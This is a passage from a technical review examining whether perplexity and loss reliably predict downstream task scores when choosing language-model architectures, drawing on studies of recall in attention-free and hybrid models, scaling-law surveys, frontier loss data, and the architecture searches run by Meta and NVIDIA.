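Suppose *f* is 1 per cent and model B's loss on those tokens is 4 nats (units of natural-log loss) higher than model A's. Where A gives the right token a probability of 0.9, B gives it about 0.016. These tokens raise B's average loss by only 0.04 nats, or its perplexity by about 4 per cent. If B is 0.04 nats better on the other 99 per cent of tokens, the two models have the same perplexity. In STAR, 0.04 nats was the whole gap between the Transformer baseline and the best evolved design.

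Strict scoring can enlarge a small deficit further. Suppose a question asks for a seven-digit phone number and only an exact answer counts. A model that gets each digit right 99 per cent of the time gets 93 per cent of the numbers right, while a model that gets each digit right 90 per cent of the time gets only 48 per cent right. If the models' probabilities match these rates, their losses differ by only about 0.1 nats per digit.

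### Recall in models without attention

Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023), in *Zoology*, looked for this effect in real text. They trained 17 models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters on the Pile, a public text collection, using 10 billion tokens for the main comparisons. Some models used attention, some used gated convolutions with filters as long as the text, and some used RWKV, a recurrent design that can be written as a convolution.

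To find tokens that call for recall, they looked for pairs of tokens that had already appeared together in the same text but were rare in the training data. If an article has mentioned Tim Rice, for example, a model that meets "Tim" again can predict "Rice" by looking back. The second tokens of such pairs made up 6.4 per cent of the text. These are the perplexities at the 360-million-parameter scale:

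| Model | All tokens | Recall tokens | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 9.44 | 1.98 | 10.62 |
| RWKV | 9.79 | 3.82 | 10.51 |
| Hyena (gated convolution) | 10.07 | 3.83 | 10.75 |
| H3 (gated convolution) | 10.38 | 4.81 | 11.00 |

RWKV's overall perplexity is less than 4 per cent higher than the attention model's. On recall tokens its loss is 0.66 nats higher, so it typically gives the right token about half the probability that the attention model does. This adds 0.042 nats to its average loss, and slightly lower loss on the other tokens offsets 0.010 nats of that.

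A search on perplexity alone would still have correctly ranked attention first here. But the difference in perplexity was only a few per cent, so a search that also rewards small caches might easily rank a design with a smaller cache higher.

In a comparison at a smaller scale, the weakness was much harder to see from overall perplexity. Arora and colleagues added three attention layers to a convolutional model but applied them only to tokens that the model had learned to select. This hybrid, with 166 million parameters, had a perplexity of 11.06, while an attention model with 125 million parameters had 11.01. The hybrid's perplexity was 3.20 on recall tokens, against 2.16 for the attention model, and 12.14 on other tokens, against 12.45. The two differences nearly cancel in the overall figure, as in the invented example. The hybrid's extra parameters probably helped it with the other tokens.

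The recall deficit also persisted in larger models. A Hyena model with 1.4 billion parameters, trained on 50 billion tokens, had a perplexity of 3.43 on recall tokens, compared with 2.41 for an attention model a twentieth of its size. In a separate test of public models with up to 7 billion parameters, RWKV's recall dropped sharply as the number of questions per text rose, but the attention models' recall did not.

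The cause is that a convolution applies the same filter to every text, so it can't adapt to the distance between two mentions of a name. Arora and colleagues trained two-layer models on an artificial recall task with texts of up to 512 tokens. Attention models with a width of 64 solved it at every length, whereas gated convolutions needed a width at least equal to the length of the text to exceed 90 per cent accuracy. Gated convolutions had passed earlier artificial recall tests, but those tests were also proxies and missed the problem because they included only one question per text.

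### From recalled tokens to task scores

Newer recurrent layers such as Mamba retain information selectively based on the input, so they might not share this weakness. *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues, 2024) compared three models with about 8 billion parameters each, trained on the same 3.5 trillion tokens: a Transformer, a model with Mamba-2 layers and no attention, and a hybrid.

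| Test | Transformer | Mamba-2 | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 standard short tests | 53.2 | 54.7 | 55.8 |
| RULER, 4,096 tokens | 77.6 | 52.1 | 82.0 |
| Average of nine tests on long documents | 40.7 | 34.3 | 40.8 |

RULER is a set of artificial tasks, such as finding a fact in long filler text. The model without attention beat the Transformer by 1.5 points on the short tests but trailed it by 25 points on RULER. A search that replaced perplexity with short tests would therefore still have missed the gap on RULER.

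The contrast was starker on the Phonebook task, in which the model reads a list of names and numbers and must give one person's number. The Transformer was nearly perfect up to its training length of 4,096 tokens, while Mamba-2 failed beyond about 1,000. In an earlier test, after 1.1 trillion tokens of training, the wrong answers tended to share several digits with the right one. Getting most digits right keeps the loss low, but the task gives credit only for the exact number.

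Longer training narrowed Mamba-2's gap with the Transformer on MMLU, a four-option test of general knowledge, but not on Phonebook. After 1.1 trillion tokens, Mamba-2 scored 29 per cent on MMLU against the Transformer's 46. After 3.5 trillion, it was only 1.4 points behind. The early gap came mostly from Mamba-2's difficulty in matching answers to their letters, rather than from a lack of knowledge. When the researchers compared the probabilities of the answers themselves, without showing lettered options, the gap was only about one point. A search that scored candidates on ordinary MMLU after a short training run would have penalised Mamba-2 for a weakness that more training fixed.

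Waleffe and colleagues matched the models' size, data and training settings, but not their loss. Their results show how much task scores can disagree under equal training. This is a weaker finding than unequal scores at equal loss would be.

### Designs with equal loss

Evidence on that point comes from Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*. They trained over 100 models from ten families of designs for the same number of steps on the same web text. They then fine-tuned the models on language-understanding tasks from the GLUE, SuperGLUE and SQuAD collections. Their results include three pairs with the same loss to two decimal places:

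| Model | Parameters | Loss | GLUE | SuperGLUE | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer Large | 738M | 1.61 | 86.4 | 78.3 | 88.6 |
| Funnel Transformer XL | 2.9B | 1.61 | 79.8 | 68.0 | 83.7 |
| Transformer Base | 223M | 1.75 | 83.8 | 74.0 | 86.3 |
| Lightweight convolution XL | 2.3B | 1.75 | 73.3 | 64.1 | 72.9 |
| MoS-Transformer Large | 800M | 1.56 | 86.5 | 79.7 | 89.1 |
| GLU-Transformer Large | 748M | 1.56 | 84.2 | 74.3 | 86.2 |

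The Funnel Transformer shortens the sequence across its layers, and the convolutional model replaces attention with convolutions. Both are several times larger than the Transformers they match in loss, yet they score about 10 points lower on SuperGLUE, even after fine-tuning. The extra parameters apparently lowered the loss without improving performance on these tasks as much. Tay and colleagues note that SuperGLUE generally requires a model to compare parts of its input with one another, which convolutions are poorly suited to do.

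The last pair is closer in size but less convincing. Its GLU model scored no better on SuperGLUE than a GLU model a third of its size, so one of the larger model's training runs may have gone badly.

A search with a fixed parameter budget wouldn't compare a design with one ten times larger, and loss predicted SuperGLUE scores much better among designs of similar size. One such comparison covers six of the designs with 738 to 800 million parameters: the Transformer, its MoS and GLU variants, Funnel, the lightweight convolution, and Performer, which approximates attention with less compute. Loss puts 13 of the 15 pairs in the same order as SuperGLUE. The other two pairs, one tie and one error, both involve the suspect GLU model. Most of the pairs are easy to order, though, because the losses range from 1.56 to 2.16, far more widely than among a search's finalists.

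Rankings also changed with size. The Evolved Transformer, which was found by architecture search, scored slightly above the standard Transformer on SuperGLUE at the two smallest sizes but 3.2 points below it at the largest, where its loss was also higher. In that case, testing at small scale was a bigger problem than using loss.

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, kept the architecture fixed and changed only the training. They generated artificial text from a known grammar, so they could calculate the lowest possible loss, 3.196. A 235-million-parameter Transformer that learned to fill in hidden words reached a loss of 3.204 with normal training. A second, trained with an added objective designed to make it less useful for later tasks, reached 3.206. On one task, a simple classifier trained on each model's internal representations scored 89.9 per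 cent with the normal model and 83.1 per cent with the other. On another task, the scores were 49.2 and 42.3 per cent.

This proves that equal loss doesn't guarantee equal usefulness, but it is less informative about ordinary searches. No ordinary search deliberately makes its candidates worse, and the effect was clearest near the lowest possible loss, which models of real text can't currently reach. The effect also matters mainly when someone adapts the model afterwards, because two models that assign the same probabilities to every text will answer every prompt in the same way, even if their internal representations differ.

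### Whether a few attention layers are enough

Most new efficient designs are hybrids, and a few attention layers can greatly improve recall. In *Zoology*, adding three full attention layers to a convolutional model with about 350 million parameters lowered its perplexity on recall tokens from 5.98 to 1.95, just below the attention model's 1.98. Waleffe and colleagues trained a hybrid with only 4 attention layers, alongside 24 Mamba-2 and 28 feed-forward layers. It did the Phonebook task perfectly on lists of up to 5,500 tokens, longer than any text in its training.

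Theory supports this too. According to *The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling* (2026), a fixed-size state limits how much a model can recall, even if its perplexity keeps falling as the text gets longer. Adding some full-attention layers removes this limit, but sliding-window layers help only with text inside the window. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) found that in a hybrid model, recurrent layers help build the query that attention layers use to look up earlier text.

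It is harder to tell from the usual scores how much attention a design needs. In *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with six kinds of linear attention, a family of recurrent layers that includes Gated DeltaNet. They varied the number of linear layers per full-attention layer from 24 to 3, and also tried models with no full attention. The recall results come from the 1.3-billion-parameter models, which were trained on 100 billion tokens.

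The average on six short tests hardly changed with the ratio. RULER scores nearly doubled from 24:1 to 3:1, and at 3:1 most designs came close to the Transformer's score or passed it. Gated DeltaNet did best on the short tests at 24:1 and on recall at 3:1. A model caches about 4 per cent as much per token at 24:1 as a Transformer with the same number of layers, compared with 25 per cent at 3:1. A search on these short tests and cache size would therefore have chosen 24:1, because the short-test average barely reflected the lost recall and the change that caused the loss also shrank the cache.

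Validation loss may have been a better guide than the short tests. Waleffe and colleagues used it to choose what share of layers would use attention. In models with 130 million parameters, loss was lowest when the share was about 8 per cent. Their final model has six Mamba-2 layers per attention layer, within the range of 3:1 to 6:1 that Wang and colleagues later recommended based on recall.

Adding attention didn't give every design good recall. Wang and colleagues found almost no recall in hybrids based on RetNet, whose memory fades at a fixed rate whatever the text contains. The 8-billion-parameter hybrid also scored below the Transformer on some questions that draw on several documents. After further training on texts of 32,000 tokens, it scored 41.9 on one version of HotpotQA, against the Transformer's 48.2, but it led 38.5 to 35.0 on RULER's version of the same test. Small changes to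 the prompt could also move an earlier hybrid's score between 10.6 and 16.2 on a similar test, so a difference of a few points between two designs may reflect the wording of the prompt.

Placement matters as well as number. Meta's search could leave attention out of some layers entirely. Huang and colleagues compared candidates with the same latency, the same architecture and the same number of layers that skipped attention:

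| Layout | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than three skipped layers in a row | 8.8% | 2.5% | 59.7% |
| No more than three in a row | 33.2% | 10.0% | 61.2% |

These layouts have equal numbers of attention layers, so cache size couldn't separate them. Their scores barely differ on WinoGrande, which offers two options, but differ roughly fourfold on the two tests in which the model has to write the answer. The comparison supports the layout rule that Huang and colleagues added to their final search, but it doesn't directly show a failure of perplexity, because they give no losses for it. They say that long runs of skipped layers reduced model quality, which their search measured by loss, so perplexity may have reflected some of the damage.

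A good design can do badly under standard training. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Competing Learning in Hybrid Architectures*, trained tiny hybrids to copy digits across gaps of 64 or 8,192 spaces. The recurrent layers learned to retrieve the digits first, which left little error for the attention layers to learn from. Freezing the recurrent layers partway through training sharply improved the attention layers' retrieval. In language models with up to 1 billion parameters, freezing the recurrent layers early in training improved loss, short-test scores and retrieval, with no change to the design. A search that used only the standard training method would therefore have undervalued the design on both loss and task scores.

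Short training runs carry a similar risk. In *Retrievit* (2026), hybrids needed about a tenth as much data as purely recurrent state-space models to reach 95 per cent accuracy on an artificial retrieval task. A design that only needs more data could therefore fail a recall test early in training.

### Long contexts and key tokens

Perplexity has a poor record of predicting how well models use long texts. *Giraffe* (2023) compared methods for extending LLaMA's context and found that ranking them by perplexity gave a different order from ranking them by retrieval and question-answering scores. *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?* (2024) reports a similar mismatch for three long-context models. It also found that LLaMA2, with a window of only 4,096 tokens, had a perplexity comparable to theirs, apparently because nearby text is enough to predict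 most tokens well.

However, distant text helps models predict more than a few tokens. *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024) found that doubling the context made over 40 per cent of tokens easier to predict in almost all settings, and consistently more tokens than it made harder. Both findings can hold, because this study lengthened the context for the same model, whereas *Zoology* compared different designs. The result means that perplexity on long texts can improve through many slight gains without the model getting better at finding a particular fact.

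One remedy is to give more weight to tokens that depend on distant text. *What is wrong with perplexity for long-context language modeling?* (Fang et al., 2025) proposed such a measure, LongPPL, which identifies those tokens by comparing a model's predictions with a long and a short context. LongPPL is meant for long texts and can do worse elsewhere. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) used it to compare ways of writing out the steps of short reasoning problems for one model, Gemma-3 4B. LongPPL reached a Spearman correlation of 0.60 or 0.62, depending on its settings, while ordinary perplexity reached 0.82.

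Some recent hybrids still have trouble with long texts. *HydraHead* (2026) reports that Jet-Nemotron-2B, whose layout came from an architecture search, does well on general reasoning but scores more than 50 points below a rival at retrieving facts from 64,000 tokens or more. The rival's developers made this comparison, and differences in training could explain part of the gap.

In a controlled comparison, the better design depended on the stage of training. *Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1* (Liu, He and Qiu, 2026) compared hybrids that combined full attention with either sliding-window or linear attention. The models had 376 million to 1 billion parameters and were trained on 50 billion tokens, in texts of up to 4,096 tokens. At that point, the sliding-window hybrids did better on texts longer than those in training. The linear-attention hybrids overtook them after another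 5 billion tokens of training on texts of up to 32,000 tokens. A search that trained its candidates only on short texts would have picked the sliding-window design for long-context work, even if it had ranked them by long-context tasks instead of perplexity.

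## Surveys of loss and task scores across many models

In controlled comparisons, some designs had a serious weakness that their perplexity did not reveal. Perplexity usually looks more useful in surveys of dozens of models, large and small, where models with lower loss tend to do better on tasks, often by a predictable amount.

### Prediction as compression

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives a general reason to expect this. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that modern AI methods mostly use the intelligence that comes from training a compressor on a very large body of data. A program can use a language model as a compressor by encoding each token in −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model gave it, so text that the model predicts better compresses to a smaller file. A token with a probability of 0.5 takes one bit, and a token with a probability of 0.125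 takes three.

Counting bits also gets round a problem with perplexity, which is an average per token and so depends on how a model splits up the text. Suppose two models read the same 1,000 characters. Model A splits them into 250 tokens and has an average loss of 2.0, for a total of 500. Model B splits them into 200 longer tokens and has an average loss of 2.4, for a total of 480. B has the higher perplexity (11.0 against 7.4) even though it predicts the text better. A fairer measure is

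bits per character = loss × tokens / (characters × ln 2)

which comes to 0.72 for A and 0.69 for B. Candidates in an architecture search normally share a tokenizer, the program that splits the text, so they don't need this correction. A survey of public models does.

In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024), Yuzhen Huang and colleagues compared bits per character with scores on 12 benchmarks for about 30 public models. The benchmarks covered knowledge and common sense, coding, and mathematics. For each area, they measured bits per character on matching text, such as GitHub code for the coding tests. In all three areas, the average score rose almost linearly as bits per character fell, with a correlation of about −0.95.

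A correlation of 0.95 is a very good fit, but it still leaves some scatter. The standard deviation around the line is 31 per cent of the standard deviation of the scores. If the models' scores had a standard deviation of 15 points, they would typically be about 5 points above or below the line. The scores of the 26 models in the STAR paper span only 2.2 points.

### Averages and single tasks

Scaling laws are formulas that predict a large model's results from those of smaller ones. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues, 2024) extends them from loss to task scores. Gadre and colleagues trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three text collections, and fitted this curve to their error rates:

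error = ε − k × e^(−γ × loss)

Here ε is the error rate of a model with very high loss, and k and γ are constants estimated from the data. When loss is high, the exponential term is close to zero and the error changes little as loss falls. The same improvement in loss therefore raises task scores less for a weak model than for a strong one. This is a problem for a search that trains small candidates briefly, because they tend to have high loss.

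Gadre and colleagues predicted the average error of two larger models on 17 tasks to within a few per cent, using runs that took a twentieth of the compute. Their predictions for individual tasks were much less accurate.

An average score is easier to predict than a score on a single task because errors on different tasks partly cancel. If a model's score on each of 16 tasks typically strays from the trend by 4 points, independently of the others, its average typically strays by only 1 point. But averaging can also hide a weakness, because a design that falls 16 points short on one task, such as finding a fact in a long document, loses only 1 point on the average.

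How well loss predicted scores also depended on the choice of tasks. Gadre and colleagues started with 46 tasks and kept the 17 on which a small model already did clearly better than chance. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Lourie, Hu and Cho examined all 46 and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39 per cent). On the rest, scores showed no trend, fluctuated, got worse as loss fell, or jumped suddenly. A designer therefore can't assume that scores on a particular task will improve predictably as loss falls.

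Perplexity mispredicts task scores partly because of how researchers score multiple-choice tests. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) examined five families of models on 12 of these tests. The scoring compares the probabilities of the possible answers, so the score depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers as well as the right one.

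Suppose one model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.10 and its strongest rival 0.08, while a second model gives them 0.20 and 0.25. The second model has a much lower loss on the correct answer (1.61 against 2.30) but gets the question wrong, while the first gets it right. Schaeffer and colleagues found that each step from raw probabilities to accuracy weakened the statistical relationship with scale. Loss on ordinary text contains even less of the information needed to predict accuracy, since that text rarely includes the wrong answers.

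### Which text to measure

Perplexity also depends on the text it is measured on. In *Paloma*, Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) objected to the common practice of reporting perplexity on one undivided body of held-out text. They built a benchmark from 546 domains, or kinds of text, to show where a model predicts well and where it doesn't. An architecture that handles web pages well may do worse on code, where a variable name can reappear hundreds of lines after its definition.

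Lourie and colleagues found that changing only the validation text, while keeping the same models and tasks, could reverse which of two training datasets seemed to give better task scores at a given loss.

Broad mixtures of text seem safer than individual datasets. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured 19 public models on three mixtures (web text, code and miscellaneous), each containing three datasets newer than the models' training data. The mixtures agreed closely, and the choice of mixture did not change the main result. Individual datasets sometimes agreed less closely.

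Even on a good mixture, some faults raise perplexity far more than they hurt task performance. Ivanov's example is a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite because it gives some real tokens zero probability, but it could be arbitrarily capable.

### Frontier models in 2026

OpenAI's data, which Pachocki published in November 2026, give the loss of 13 base models going back to GPT-3.5 and cover a far wider range of ability than any academic survey. A base model is one that has finished pretraining but has not yet been trained to follow instructions or reason at length. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, finds it fascinating how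 well loss still correlates with perceived performance.

That range includes a long stretch where loss hardly changed but ability did. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in loss, though they came out almost three years apart. Yet GPT-4 scores 126 and GPT-5.2 scores 153 on the Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks.

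Four OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025 clearly show the mismatch. The losses and the first set of scores come from a reply to Pachocki by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, as reported by oaoage in *Anthropic の研究* (2026). The last column gives Epoch AI's own scores.

| Model | Loss of base model | Capability index in Kaplan's reply | Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 |
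| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss but comes third on both indices. GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss but are about 15 points apart. The main difference is that OpenAI trained o1 and o3 to reason, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) credits that training with much of the gap between GPT-4o and o3. It comes after pretraining, so a base model's loss can't reflect it. The two models without reasoning training are GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, and GPT-4.5 has both the lower loss and the higher score.

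Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss "an excellent research tool" that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but objects to using it as the basis for a limit on AI development. Architecture search uses loss in roughly the way Kaplan approves of. All candidates get the same training, so better reinforcement learning for one of them can't distort the ranking. The ranking could still be wrong if one design gained more from later training than another with the same loss. These figures don't test that, because they don't separate the effect of a model's architecture from everything else that changed between releases.

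In 2026 the mismatch reversed. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the AI evaluation group METR, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. If task scores followed loss, their improvement should have sped up as well.

Task scores stayed close to their earlier trend, at least on the usual indices. GPT-5.2 scored 153.3 on Epoch AI's index in December 2025, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 161.1 the following July. That is a rate of about 13 points a year, compared with the 14 points a year that Epoch AI reports for the best models since September 2024. Techkoll, in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), reports that METR found no matching break in this index or in its own.

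METR's researchers tentatively explain this by suggesting that models also differ in how well they use extra output tokens, such as long written reasoning. A model that gets better at this can score higher on benchmarks while its loss stays almost the same. Overfeed.news quotes OpenAI as finding that written reasoning does not reduce perplexity, which is consistent with this explanation. Two layouts with equal loss might therefore differ in how well they use a long chain of reasoning, for instance because one is worse at retrieving information from its earlier output, but this is untested.

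Some of the sudden fall in loss could also come from the measurement. The held-out data come from OpenAI's own code, and the blog Don't Worry About the Vase reports that OpenAI admits the sample is small. According to the same blog, the figures may not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Techkoll reports that METR's estimate of the acceleration ranges from four to ten times, depending on how METR fits the trend. Anthropic's loss, measured on different data, also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly, so a quirk of OpenAI's test set is unlikely to explain all of the acceleration.

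Ivanov's survey puts a number on how far ability can drift while perplexity stays fixed. It covers open-weight reasoning models with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and predicts each one's score on Epoch AI's index from two things:

score = a + b × loss of the base model + c × release date

The loss is adjusted for differences in tokenizer. The formula accounts for 90 per cent of the variance in scores (R² = 0.90), but release date explains part of that, so the figure doesn't show how well perplexity alone would predict scores. At a fixed perplexity, scores rise by 6.9 points a year (95 per cent confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). Two models with equal perplexity, released 18 months apart, would therefore differ by about 10 points, slightly more than the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5.

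### When only the design changes

Public models differ in their training data as well as their architecture, and data may account for more of the variation. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of training recipes and text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. At their largest compute budget, better data raised efficiency 12-fold, while improvements to the models, including architecture and training settings, raised it 3.7-fold.

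Patel and Han compared these models by their average score on ten fairly easy tests. They chose this over loss on a fixed text, which is less noisy but favors models whose training data happens to resemble that text. An architecture search doesn't have this problem, since every candidate trains on the same data.

*LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) asks whether the relationship between losses survives a change of architecture. Across thousands of saved models, the loss on one dataset predicts the loss on another through a curve of this form:

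loss on B = K × (loss on A − E_A)^κ + E_B

E_A and E_B are the lowest losses the models could reach on each dataset, and K and κ set the curve's slope and shape. When dataset B is a set of test questions, the loss measures how much probability a model gives to the right answers. Mayilvahanan and colleagues changed one ingredient at a time and found that changing the pretraining data moved models onto a different curve. Changing the model's size, the tokenizer or the training settings, or replacing a Llama-style Transformer with Mamba, had little effect. They conclude that developers can choose an architecture for training efficiency and rely on data for task performance.

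If that held for every task, an architecture search could safely use perplexity. It seems to conflict with the large gaps in task scores that Tay and colleagues found between designs with equal loss. But they fine-tuned their models before testing them, and the designs in their clearest pairs differed several-fold in size. Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested pretrained models without fine-tuning them, and measured loss on the answers instead of accuracy.

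The results also depend on the tasks. Mamba falls on the same curve as Llama, which fits what Waleffe and colleagues found on short tests. Their attention-free model did far worse on recall from long texts, but a survey built mainly on short questions would not show this, so both sets of results can be right.

### Close competitors

The surveys also cover a much wider range of models than a search does. Ivanov's largest model has about 125 times as many parameters as the smallest, while the finalists in STAR were all roughly the same size, with losses within 0.04 of one another. Across a range as wide as Ivanov's, even a rough measure ranks most pairs correctly.

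The survey by Yuzhen Huang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95, which corresponds to 90 per cent of pairs in the right order if scores are normally distributed. If a search's candidates have losses only a tenth as spread out as those of the surveyed models, with the same scatter around the line, the range-restriction formula gives a correlation of 0.29. Perplexity then orders only 59 per cent of pairs correctly.

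That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because some of the scatter among public models comes from differences in training data, and a search trains every candidate on the same data. If this halved the scatter, the correlation would be 0.52 and perplexity would rank 67 per cent of pairs correctly. Both spreads are invented for the example, but a designer could measure the real ones by training a few dozen candidates and testing them all on tasks.

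The best measurement of this kind for close competitors compares training data, not architectures. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) trained models on 25 collections of text at a range of sizes up to 1 billion parameters, with three random seeds each, to test how often small runs can be used to identify the better of two collections. Rankings at 150 million parameters matched those at 1 billion for about 80 per cent of pairs, a tau of 0.6. None of the eight scaling-law methods tested did better for the same compute than comparing models at one small size.

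*DataDecide* also found that the probabilities a small model gives to the answers are a better score than its accuracy, which is crude when most answers are guesses. On several benchmarks, including MMLU and HellaSwag, these probabilities picked the better collection more than 80 per cent of the time, using 0.01 per cent of the compute of the full-size runs. An architecture search could score its candidates the same way, which would give a measure that is fine-grained like loss but taken on the tasks themselves.

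In the normal model of selection, a tau of 0.6 corresponds to a correlation of 0.81, just short of the 0.83 a proxy needs for an even chance of finding the best of 16 candidates. Architectures may be harder or easier than text collections to rank from small runs. The Evolved Transformer, which lost its early lead at the largest size, is one case where choosing from small runs would have led to the wrong design.

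## Architecture searches that tested or replaced their proxies

*DataDecide* measured how well small training runs rank text datasets. The closest evidence for architectures comes from teams that ran a search and published some check on their scores. Most of these teams measured or modelled latency, but still judged quality by loss or a closely related measure.

### Meta's search

Huang and colleagues designed MobileLLM-Flash for assistants on phones. They wanted the first token to appear within four seconds of a prompt of about 2,000 tokens. Their search had five steps:

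1. They started from a trained model with 1.8 billion parameters and 16 layers. Each candidate is a pruned copy of it, with fewer or narrower layers. Every remaining layer has full attention, sliding-window attention or no attention, which allows about 70 billion combinations.
2. To decide what to prune, they ran 600 million tokens through the model. They then removed the channels with the weakest signals and the layers that changed their input least. Everything else kept its trained weights.
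3. They timed about 800 untrained candidates on a Galaxy S25 and fitted the latency model described earlier (R² of 0.97).
4. They ran 200 trials, eight at a time. For each batch, the program chose designs that seemed likely to extend the Pareto front, given their predicted latency and the results so far. Each trial trained one candidate on 2.6 billion tokens and recorded its loss.
5. They picked three designs from the front and trained each on another 500 billion tokens, followed by 800 billion tokens of instruction tuning.

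Meta therefore agrees with Liquid AI about speed but not about quality. Huang and colleagues replaced parameter and FLOP counts with phone timings because the counts ranked designs poorly. They kept loss as the measure of quality, citing scaling-law research that found it predicts task performance. Their evidence for replacing the counts is much stronger than their evidence for keeping loss, because they compared counts with latency for 100 designs but report no such comparison between loss and task scores. They did test a few trained candidates on tasks, to choose the loss that a design had to beat.

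Both of the ranking checks that Huang and colleagues published compare one loss with another. In one check, the candidates ranked in the same order after 10,000 training steps as after 120,000. They conclude that 2.6 billion tokens are enough to predict the order after 500 billion. But if 10,000 steps correspond to 2.6 billion tokens and the batch size stayed the same, 120,000 steps are only about 31 billion tokens.

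The other check was whether pruning distorts the ranking. For 20 designs, they compared the losses of pruned models with those of models trained from scratch. Kendall's tau was 0.74, so about 165 of the 190 pairs of designs were in the same order. This matters most to someone who wants to reuse a design with fresh weights. Meta released pruned models, so the ranking after long training was more important to it.

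Task results led to one change, a rule against long runs of layers without attention. A person had to notice this pattern and forbid it in the search.

The finished models are weak evidence that the search objective was a good one. These are the times to first token for a 2,000-token prompt, the length Meta used in the search:

| Approximate size | LFM2 | MobileLLM-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| 350M | 2.18 s | 2.78 s |
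| 650M to 700M | 6.01 s | 3.34 s |
| 1.2B to 1.4B | 8.41 s | 9.08 s |

LFM2 was faster at two of the three sizes. Meta's headline figure of up to 1.8 times faster prefill comes from the middle row, where LFM2's time looks wrong. The same LFM2 model took 2.05 seconds for 1,000 tokens and 8.24 seconds for 4,000. Its time rose by only 37 per cent from 2,000 to 4,000 tokens, although the work should at least double. Meta's largest model took more than twice the four-second target.

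### One search with two objectives

Meta didn't repeat its search with FLOPs as the objective, so its results don't show how much the phone timings improved the designs. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Flash* (Fu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) did run a comparison of this kind. It searched for combinations of attention, feed-forward layers and two kinds of recurrent layer, Mamba2 and DeltaNet, once with a limit on decode latency and once with a limit of 500 million parameters. It measured latency for one request on an A100 data-centre GPU.

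| | Latency search | Parameter search |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 837M | 497M |
| Decode time, relative | 100 | 96 |
| Attention layers | 2 | 6 |
| Perplexity | 20.70 | 23.06 |
| Average of eight short tasks | 51.0 | 49.2 |

The parameter search found a model with 41 per cent fewer parameters, but it was only 4 per cent faster and lost 1.8 points of accuracy, a poor trade for a designer who wanted speed. Attention layers have few parameters but are slow during decoding, so a limit on parameters favours models that use them.

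Both searches judged quality by perplexity after a short training run. Fu and colleagues call this a reliable proxy for final task performance and support it with a Spearman correlation of 0.89. But that correlation is between perplexity after a short run and perplexity after a full one, so it doesn't directly test whether perplexity predicts task scores.

Their other results allow a rough check of whether perplexity predicts task scores. They trained the winning design and six alternatives of equal latency on 100 billion tokens. Perplexity and the average score on the eight tasks put 18 of the 21 pairs of designs in the same order, a tau of 0.71. The other three pairs are all among the worst three designs, whose task scores differ by only 0.3 points. In this case, choosing by perplexity would have found the best design.

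Agreement was slightly lower in a separate comparison of 12 designs with 500 million parameters each, where perplexity ordered 53 of the 65 untied pairs correctly. Six of the 12 errors involve the design with only attention layers, which ranked tenth by perplexity but fourth on the tasks. This fits the suggestion that perplexity undervalues attention. But noise could also explain the mismatch, because 11 of the 12 designs scored within 0.6 points of one another.

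*Composer* (Acun, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) also aimed to replace the manual design of hybrids. It searches with small models and then extrapolates the best designs to larger sizes. Acun and colleagues report lower validation loss than Llama 3.2 and earlier designs from 350 million to 8 billion parameters, and average task accuracy up to 2 to 2.1 per cent higher. Loss and task scores therefore improved together even after a large change of scale, which is encouraging for small-scale search. But comparing winners with baselines can't show whether loss ranked the candidates correctly.

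Some searches don't measure task scores. Sun and colleagues used their roofline estimates to find a design as fast as Qwen2.5-0.5B on a Jetson Orin, then trained both designs on the same data. Their design had 19 per cent lower perplexity on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles. They call this a downstream evaluation, but it is the same kind of measure on a different text.

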